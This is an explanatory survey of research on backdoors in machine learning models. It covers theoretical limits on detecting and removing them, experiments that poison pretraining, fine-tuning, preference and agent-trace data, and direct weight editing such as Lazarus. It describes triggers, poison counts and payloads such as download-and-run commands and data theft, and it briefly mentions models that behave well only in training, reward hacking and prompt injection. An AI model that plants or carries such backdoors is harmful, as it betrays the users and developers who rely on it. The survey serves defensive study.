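This general method can take exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence also exists. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given endpoint 30 questions deep with probability 2^−30, so a tree with 1,000 endpoints sends fewer than one random input in a million that deep. But if *f* and *f\** differ on at most a 2^−60 fraction of inputs, the trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least 60. The trigger is almost certainly less than 30 questions deep in *f*, so it must be more than 30 deep in *f\**. The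 defender can therefore check an input by running the tree on it once and counting the questions.

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can defeat every efficient defence for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. In the construction by Christiano and colleagues, the original model computes a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker replaces the key with one that works everywhere except at *x\**, writes in the wrong answer for *x\**, and obfuscates the result. A defender who can read the program but lacks the original key cannot tell that the answer is wrong, because right and wrong answers look equally random.

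Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that cooperates when subtle cues indicate it is in training and misbehaves when those cues are missing. They doubt that relearning would be a satisfying defence against such a model, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. Methods that examine how a model reaches its answer, like counting the questions in a decision tree, seem more promising to them, but they have few examples of such methods.

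### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has detected and does no harm if there are none. It builds on a 1980s trick for correcting a faulty program without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add 37 and 45, a user can pick a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20 = 57, 45 − 20 = 25 and 57 + 25 = 82. The chance that any of the three calls is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

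A similar method works on a model that predicts a number, if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To predict the answer for an input *x\**, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with *x\**, chosen so that each looks like an ordinary input on its own. The model is probably accurate on both. The defender extrapolates from the model's two answers to estimate the answer at *x\**, then repeats the process and takes the median of the estimates. A backdoor set off by *x\** has no effect, because the defender does not run the model on *x\**.

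The method reduces accuracy. With *n* input numbers, the suspect model's typical error must be 20*n* times smaller than the error the defender will accept, which is a factor of 2,000 for 100 inputs. The attacker can still control the prediction within that accepted error. An improved version stops the attacker from biasing the average prediction and loses less accuracy, but it needs some labelled data and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless. The method also extends to polynomials, but loses much more accuracy.

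For yes-or-no tasks, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues build an entire clean model. Any such task can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs in some group are "yes". Their method requires every weight to be either zero or fairly large, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities have nonzero weight, and a backdoor that is triggered rarely enough cannot change that list. The defender then estimates the weights from new labelled data. The new model is essentially the same whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

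These guarantees have demanding conditions:

- The task must be close to one of these simple forms.
- The inputs must be spread evenly over a known range, which photographs and text are not.
- The attacker may control the model but not the task.
- The suspect model must be accurate enough on average, which the defender can test. For a four-question decision tree with 16 inputs, it may be wrong on only about one input in 9,000.

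Without this kind of structure, removal can be as hard as training a new model. If the correct labels follow no pattern, for example, the defender learns no more from querying the suspect model than from the same number of new labelled examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether common real-world tasks have a suitable structure.

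### Spare capacity

A developer who trains on other people's data could try to stop a backdoor from forming. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows that whether poisoning can create one depends on memorisation capacity, defined as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a kind of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. Poisoning can create a backdoor if and only if this capacity is at least one for the inputs that the available triggers can produce.

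The toy classifier with two inputs has spare capacity because *x2* is always 0 in clean data, so the weight on *x2* can store a second rule. A linear classifier with *d* inputs whose data vary in only *s* dimensions has a capacity of at least *d* − *s*. If *d* is large enough compared with *s*, even a random pattern works as a trigger, and the attacker needs to know very little about the data. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny fraction of the total.

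By contrast, if ordinary data fill a solid region on both sides of a linear classifier's boundary, tilting the boundary changes the answer for some ordinary inputs. The capacity is then zero, and poisoning cannot create a backdoor. But this result holds only if the classifier makes no errors on clean data, so a backdoor may be possible if the developer tolerates a few.

Manoj and Blum also prove that an algorithm for filtering out poisoned examples can be turned into one for learning a trigger-resistant model from the poisoned data, and vice versa, as long as poisoned examples are a small enough minority. But they assume that the developer knows every possible trigger and that no trigger changes an input's correct label.

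### When a trigger is just another feature

Without assumptions like these, a filter cannot distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct and the pictures fairly plausible, but adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". Models trained on the unaltered data had a similar weakness involving tennis balls, though nobody had planted it, so there is no obvious basis for a filter to remove the hats but keep the tennis balls.

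Existing defences therefore depend on assumptions that attackers can try to violate. Some assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, or that they do not improve the model's performance on clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning that adding one more example with the trigger changes the model's output on similar examples more than adding one with any other feature would. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one first. To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They looked for groups of images that strongly influenced the model's output on one another,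 and removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups, or 20% in one case.

Across eight attacks, models retrained on the remaining images classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% before the defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

In one of the eight cases, the assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and a random half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data fixed this, but Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not have had.

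### How these results fit with undetectability

These results are compatible with the undetectability proofs, because they concern different routes into the model and different goals for the defender.

| Result | Route into the model | Defender's goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature construction | Direct change to the model | Detect by queries alone | Infeasible |
| Random Fourier features | Tampered random numbers | Detect by reading the weights | Infeasible |
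| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | Reconstruct the rule from examples | Feasible |
| Christiano and colleagues | Direct choice of the model | Flag a random trigger on arrival | Feasible for learnable classes, infeasible for general circuits |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Any | Remove the backdoor | Feasible for some simple tasks |

The random Fourier features backdoor lies outside Kaneko's theorem because its key enters through the random numbers. Kaneko argues that no one can efficiently compute suitable random numbers from labelled examples of a hard rule, because that computation and the training together would be an efficient way to learn the rule, which contradicts its hardness. Similarly, the obfuscated models of Christiano and colleagues require an attacker who can write the model directly, whereas someone who only poisons labels has to accept whatever training produces.

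Kaneko's theorem does not make poisoned backdoors detectable, because a buyer needs triggered examples to use it. A rule that is easy to reconstruct from examples might still be very hard to notice without them. For example, the random Fourier features backdoor is undetectable, but anyone who sees one input before and after triggering can recover its key.

Removal can work even on an undetectable backdoor because the defender doesn't check whether the model has one. If a bank's credit scores were close to a linear function of evenly spread inputs, the bank could apply removal to an outside firm's model and use it without trusting the firm. But the bank could probably train its own model cheaply for such a simple task.

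## Experiments that plant a backdoor through training data

Researchers who plant a backdoor through training data can train a second model without the poisoned examples, and comparing the two models can show that the poisoned data caused the behaviour. They can also measure how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

### How training learns a trigger

The toy classifier described earlier computes the score *w1*·*x1* + *w2*·*x2*, where *w1* is 2, *w2* is 0 and *x2* is the trigger. Training such a classifier commonly involves converting the score into a probability of "yes". A score of 2 gives 88%, 0 gives 50% and −2 gives 12%. Each training example then changes each weight in proportion to the product of the error in that probability and the weight's input.

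Suppose an attacker adds an example with *x1* = −1 and *x2* = 1 and labels it "yes". The classifier gives "yes" a probability of 12%, so the error is 0.88. The example pushes *w2* up by 0.88 units and, because *x1* is negative, pushes *w1* down by the same amount. Lowering *w1* would damage ordinary performance, but clean examples counteract it. Each correctly labelled example with *x1* at 1 or −1 pushes *w1* up by 0.12, so 99 of them push it up by about 11.8. They don't change *w2*, so further poisoned examples keep raising it until the trigger outweighs *x1*.

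Clean examples can also help a model connect the payload to the trigger rather than to something else the poisoned examples share. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The rest of the data were correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network could fit these data by learning either that the patch always means 7 or that it means 7 only on the digits 0 to 4.

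After this training, the model classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while at most 0.3% of unpatched images were labeled 7. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. With or without the extra images, the backdoor worked almost every time on patched digits from 0 to 4, so they affected only how often it worked on other digits.

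### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues began in 2017 with a digit classifier that was 99.5% accurate. Their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in a corner that was dark in every ordinary image, so the trigger played the same role as *x2*. They added the trigger to copies of some training images, mislabeled the copies and retrained the network.

Ninety runs covered every way of making the network misread one digit as another. In every run, the attack worked on at least 99.91% of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Another version shifted each digit up by one, so a triggered 3 was classified as a 4. This worked on 99.44% of images, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the original network. The attack succeeded even when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set.

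The street-sign experiments used 8,612 photographs and three categories: stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were pictures about the size of a sticky note, pasted digitally onto the signs.

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limit signs | Stop signs misread as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
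| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the bomb trigger, accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 12 percentage points. The averages hide this drop, but a buyer who checked each category separately could have noticed it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was only one sign.

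The researchers then simulated a user who downloads the American model and adapts it to Swedish signs by keeping the layers that process the image and retraining the final layers on clean Swedish photographs. The trigger lowered the adapted model's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a fall from 72.7% to 70.2% in a model adapted from an original without the backdoor. The attacker could cause errors but could not choose which wrong label the model gave. The researchers also tried multiplying the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20 before the user downloaded the model. This lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

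### Poisoned images with correct labels

Anyone who looked through Gu and colleagues' poisoned data would have found stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label poisoning avoids such mislabelling by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target category, as Khaddaj and colleagues did with computer-generated hats on cats.

The model can get these labels right without using the trigger, which makes the attack harder. In the toy classifier, an example with *x1* = 1, *x2* = 1 and the label "yes" already has a probability of 88%, so it pushes *w2* up by only 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the mislabelled example. Turner and colleagues (2019) weakened the natural features of the poisoned images to make the trigger more useful to the model. In the toy classifier, reducing *x1* to 0 would increase the push on *w2* to 0.5. Even so, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) note in *The 'Sure'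 Trap* that clean-label attacks often need a larger share of poisoned data than attacks with wrong labels.

Hidden-trigger poisoning, which Saha and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the trigger out of the training images and reveals it only when the attacker uses the backdoor. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a dog with the trigger as a cat. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a cat and changes its pixels slightly so that a network's internal representation of it resembles that of a dog with the trigger. A person still sees a correctly labelled cat, but training on many such pictures teaches the model to classify that kind of representation as "cat". Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models, which learned responses to secret prompts that never appeared in the training text. Searching the data for mislabelled examples or a repeated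 pattern would miss attacks of this kind.

### How many documents a language model needs

Experiments on pretraining language models used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. This makes large models look safe, because the attacker would have to supply so much data. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, it trained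 three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish when they saw the trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable degradation.

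With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset was tiny:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens in total
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. The largest model therefore had about 22 times as much clean data for each poisoned document, but the result changed little. The toy classifier suggests that this is partly because clean data without the trigger do not push *w2* back down. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

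They checked the result with another payload, a switch from English to German, in Pythia, an openly documented language model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from checkpoints about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through. Each checkpoint acquired a strong backdoor after four batches of poisoned text, however much clean text came before. When they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the rule.

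### Fine-tuning, and decay under clean training

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% attack success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that such formulas are sensitive to the choice of data.

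However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

The order of the training data also affects how well a backdoor survives. In most runs, the poison was mixed evenly through the data. When all of it came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success almost to zero. Further clean pretraining also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, but slowly, and at a rate that depended on how the poison had been distributed. Clean training therefore weakens a backdoor more in a real network than in the toy classifier, because its updates can change weights that the backdoor uses.

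### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Most users never meet a model straight after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed backdoors through the later stages. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer's terminal. This post-training used only clean data and had three stages:

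- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate good answers, about half of them on terminal tasks.
- Preference training taught it to favour the safer of two answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing 200 terminal tasks correctly.

The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, which changes what runs on the user's computer without changing the payload. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an "ordinary" trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines.

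The team ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if the payload appeared at least once. The table gives the averages of three training runs at 0.1% poison, after all post-training.

| Model size | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the largest model, the backdoor's average success rate with the ordinary string rose from 30.2% after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format, to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The next two stages of post-training barely changed it. Poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

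These results depended on how the poison was written. The most effective documents stated the trigger rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as technical documentation. Documents that imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a belief it can apply in a new format, whereas the imitated conversations teach a pattern of response that later training easily overwrites.

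The headline figures are also higher because they allow 32 tries per prompt. In a single try, the 4-billion-weight model produced the payload 50.9% of the time with the ordinary string and 1.8% with the rare one. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. An attacker who can reach many users may need only one success, but the risk to any one user on a single occasion is much lower than the headline figures.

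The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the tasks also differed. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a fairly natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and the team had removed any that asked to download or install something. Reported leakage was at most 0.06% of samples, but those tests used general terminal tasks, not setup requests with a different file path. Some of the 92.7% may therefore be a response to setup requests in general. Clean models never produced the payload, so the poison must have caused it.

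### Why 250 documents were enough in one study and not the other

Hu and colleagues' agents did not produce the payload in any of five runs with 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-weight model produced it on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents, so differences this small are probably noise. Souly and colleagues' result looks very different, but the two teams measured different things.

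| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Any gibberish | One exact command |
| Time of test | End of pretraining | After three more stages of training |
| Format of test | Similar to the poisoned text | Conversation format absent from the poison |
| Measure of success | Average rise in perplexity | At least one success in 32 tries |
| Result with 250 documents | Worked at every size | 0% in all five runs |

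Almost any random text counts as gibberish, so the model only has to stop writing coherently. But the agent has to reproduce a specific command correctly, in a setting that did not appear in the poisoned text.

Counting documents also exaggerates the gap, because Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter. Their 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, close to Souly and colleagues' 420,000. With a similar amount of poison, then, models reliably produced gibberish after pretraining, but they produced a command only occasionally after post-training.

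Souly and colleagues taught poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the success rate of the German-switching backdoor fell almost to zero. Hu and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe this earlier study as showing that backdoors survive post-training. Souly and colleagues' training directly opposed the payload, while Hu and colleagues' clean data did not have to teach the agent anything about its trigger or the attacker's command, which may be why their backdoor survived.

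### Poisoned human feedback

Many developers also train language models on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. An annotator who wants to plant a backdoor can choose the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a trigger.

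Rando and Tramèr (2023) used this method in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* to plant a backdoor whose trigger worked on harmful requests in general, rather than on a particular topic. Clarke and colleagues report that the attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. The poisoned data has to corrupt the reward model and then, through its scores, the language model, which probably makes this attack harder than poisoning examples that the model imitates directly.

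The two kinds of poisoning can also reinforce each other. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusals (2%) in a fine-tuning dataset. The models then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but clean preference training reduced that rate almost to zero. Poisoning 5% of the preference comparisons without poisoning the fine-tuning data had almost no effect. Together, the two attacks worked on models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but not on one with 1.7 billion. The clean preference training had therefore left some of the original backdoor in the larger models, and the poisoned reward model could restore it.

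The smallest model was vulnerable when the team used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons gave 92.8% attack success. Poisoning 1% of the comparisons and 0.5% of the refusals gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues present the second attack as a better use of the same amount of poisoning, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the two attacks used different numbers of poisoned examples.

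### Poisoned records of agents at work

Developers often train agents on traces, records of what another agent observed and did during a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) added poisoned traces to the training data of two kinds of agent. The payload was an extra action that sent private information to the attacker while the agent continued its task.

The training data for an agent that handled retail customers' requests included about 4,000 clean examples. Forty poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1.02%, and 100 gave 97.13%. For an agent that browsed websites, the payload appeared only with at least 225 poisoned examples out of about 45,000, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. These thresholds are similar in scale to those for ordinary fine-tuning, even though the payload was an action.

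The attacker does not need access to the dataset. Developers collect many traces by letting a capable "teacher" model explore websites and tools, so an attacker who controls one of those sites can hide instructions there. If the teacher follows them, its mistake becomes a training example for a smaller model. In the retail experiment, 5% of the collected examples were poisoned, and the trained agent then followed the same instructions every time. In the web experiment, where other models first filtered out poor traces, 2.3% of the examples were poisoned, and the agent followed the instructions 91.65% of the time.

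The trigger here was the hidden instruction itself, so part of the effect was ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues found that without the poisoned training, the instructions worked 17% of the time on the retail agent and 41% on the web agent, so the training made an unreliable attack reliable.

The poisoned agents completed more tasks than the original models, since most of their training data was useful. The retail agent's task success rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a developer watching that number would see only an improvement. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove a backdoor planted through directly poisoned data. Over three rounds, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, and the trigger never appeared during this training, so nothing discouraged the payload.

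### Harmless-looking training pairs

Most poisoned examples contain the output the attacker wants the model to produce, which a filter can look for. Tan and colleagues built a poisoned dataset in which no answer contained anything harmful. They added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each with the single word "Sure" as the answer. They also included an equal number of other harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions.

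After training on more than about 50 poisoned examples, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters began almost every answer to a triggered request with "Sure". They usually went on to give the harmful answer. The attack succeeded up to about 80% of the time, compared with less than 15% without the trigger. Dataset size, which ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, made little difference. Presumably, the models already had the relevant knowledge, and agreeing to the request was enough to make them share it. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure" but stopped there, so the attack almost never succeeded.

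This experiment paired harmful requests with harmless answers, so a filter that read the prompts could have flagged them. When Tan and colleagues made the requests harmless too, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to say "Sure" reliably. Attack success in the smaller Llama model was then only about 20%, compared with 5% without the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues planted a backdoor using training data that had no visible connection to the payload. They told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular first name. These poisoned lists contained no German words, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The team then trained a copy on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written without the German instruction for prompts that didn't contain the name.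 This copy answered in German to 72.0% of ordinary questions that contained the name and to none of the questions without it. When the team used twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the copy answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated data written by another copy of itself. To explain why clean data strengthened the effect, Clarke and colleagues propose a simple formula for the fraction of the trait that appears with the trigger:

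*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*np* + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*nc*))

Here *np* and *nc* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* are how strongly training limits changes in the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. A name is a small part of a prompt, so *c* is much larger than *a*. With only poisoned examples, training can link the German to the task of writing numbers, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. Adding clean lists prevents this, so training links the German to the name instead.

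With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%, for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples with *q* = 1 raises this to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. The team chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the match with the experiment does not test the formula. The formula also does not explain why a different model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

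Testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is mixed into a larger dataset. Clarke and colleagues also saw this with examples of a model gaming its grading criteria when prompted to. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when the examples made up 20% of a dataset of the same size.

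### Frontier models

In these experiments, the largest model that researchers poisoned from the start of pretraining had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with size in their experiments. But that trend comes from three sizes up to 4 billion weights, and individual runs at 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% success with the ordinary string. Neither team tested the stage of training on high-quality data that commercial developers often add between pretraining and post-training.

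More complicated payloads are another gap. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, so Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Hu and colleagues did plant a dangerous action, but it was a fixed command. They did not test payloads that adapt to context, such as one that makes a coding agent add a different subtle flaw to each program.

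It is also unclear how the amount of poison needed for a dangerous action grows with the size of the dataset. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, they used about 500,000 short documents. If the number of poisoned documents matters, as it did for backdoors that produce gibberish, 500,000 might also be enough for a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. If the percentage matters, an attacker would need about 50 million. Their main experiments cannot settle this because they all used the same amount of data.

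## Experiments that plant a backdoor by changing weights directly

Poisoned data affects a model only by changing its weights, so an attacker who can edit a checkpoint doesn't need poisoned data. In the toy classifier, the attacker can change the weight from 0 to 5 directly instead of raising it gradually with poisoned examples. In a real model, the hard part is working out which of several billion weights to change, and by how much. Human experts used to do this, but in 2026 AI agents began to do it on request.

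### Direct editing before 2026

Liu and colleagues' 2018 attack combined training with editing by retraining only selected neurons (single units of a layer, each with its own weights) to recognise the trigger. Dumford and Scheirer in 2020, and Hong, Carlini and Kurakin in 2022, planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing the weights without any retraining. Hong and colleagues called their backdoors "handcrafted".

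In 2024, Li and colleagues applied direct editing to language models with a method called BadEdit, which adapts a technique for correcting a model's facts. A language model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, store many associations, such as the one between a country and its capital. An editor can add an association by changing a layer's weight matrix *W* to

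*W′* = *W* + *α*·*d*·*k*ᵀ

The edit changes the layer's output by *α*·(*k*·*z*)·*d* when the layer receives an internal state *z*. The editor chooses *k* so that *k*·*z* is close to zero for ordinary text and large for the target text, and chooses *d* to favour the desired answer. If *α* is 5, a *k*·*z* of 0.01 on ordinary text adds 0.05·*d* to the output, while a *k*·*z* of 4 on the target text adds 20·*d*. The target text might be the name of a country when the edit corrects a fact, and it is the trigger when the edit plants a backdoor.

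According to *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, these methods still needed an expert to choose the layer, collect background statistics or derive the formula for the update. *Lazare, veni foras* says that such edits also give less control over the exact wording as the payload gets longer, which is a serious weakness if the payload has to be a working command.

### How Lazarus works

Microsoft researchers published *Lazare, veni foras* in November 2026. Their method, Lazarus, makes a language model write an exact sequence of tokens when the trigger appears. It edits the last feed-forward layer, where each neuron has a gate. A neuron reads the internal state *h*, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and contributes

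silu(*g*·*h*) × (*s*·*h*) × *d*

Here *g*, *s* and *d* are the neuron's weights. The first factor is the gate, the second scales the result, and *d* is a direction that makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

The gate function, silu(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e^−*z*), is near zero for strongly negative scores and roughly equal to *z* for large positive ones. Silu(−10) is about −0.0005 and silu(10) is about 10, so if a neuron's gate score is −10 on ordinary text and 10 on the trigger, its gate is about 22,000 times stronger when the trigger is present. Doubling the gate's weights doubles both scores, which raises the ratio to almost 500 million, since silu(−20) is about −0.00000004 and silu(20) is about 20.

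Lazarus uses dormant neurons, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. It assigns one neuron to each token of the payload, so a seven-token payload needs about seven neurons. The first neuron responds to the trigger and pushes the model towards the first token. The next responds to the trigger followed by that token and pushes the model towards the second token, and so on.

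Large models have many dormant neurons. The researchers silenced 128 neurons at a time in models with 8 and 27 billion weights and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed on ordinary text, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. It stayed below 0.001 in both models. If silencing the chosen neurons gives an average divergence of *κ*, the edit shifts the probability of any set of next tokens by an average of at most about √(*κ*/2), which is 2.2 percentage points when *κ* is 0.001. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, one neuron per token is enough to produce the payload.

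The proof assumes that a single direction in the model's internal state separates each triggered moment from all the ordinary inputs considered, and it guarantees nothing about other inputs. To test whether this assumption was realistic, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers to recognise the trigger from the internal state, and the classifiers were often accurate on new tasks. But for triggers that appeared during a task, classifiers did better than chance even when the text stopped just before the trigger. Some of their accuracy therefore came from the surrounding task, which weakens the evidence that the trigger itself is easy to separate.

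### How well Lazarus worked

The main experiments used language models that act as agents in a computer terminal. The payload was a harmless command that prints a short marker. The table gives results for a trigger that appeared during a task, such as in a program's output.

| Model | Edited neurons | Examples used | Attack success | Leakage | Change on ordinary text (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
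| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

The smaller model has more than 12,000 neurons in its last feed-forward layer. With just seven triggered examples and sixteen ordinary ones, seven of those neurons produced the payload almost every time. More examples mainly reduced the side effects. In the larger model, the side effects were small from the start, and more examples made the attack succeed more often instead.

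These figures come from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the model the text up to the trigger, supplied the payload one token at a time, and checked whether the model predicted each next token. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) gives an attack success rate of about 99% for the 8-billion-weight model when it had to produce the whole payload by itself, with leakage of 0.14% in one setup. That leakage is consistent with the table's zero for this model, which rests on 2,169 untriggered sessions. A true rate of up to about 0.14% could produce no cases in a sample of that size.

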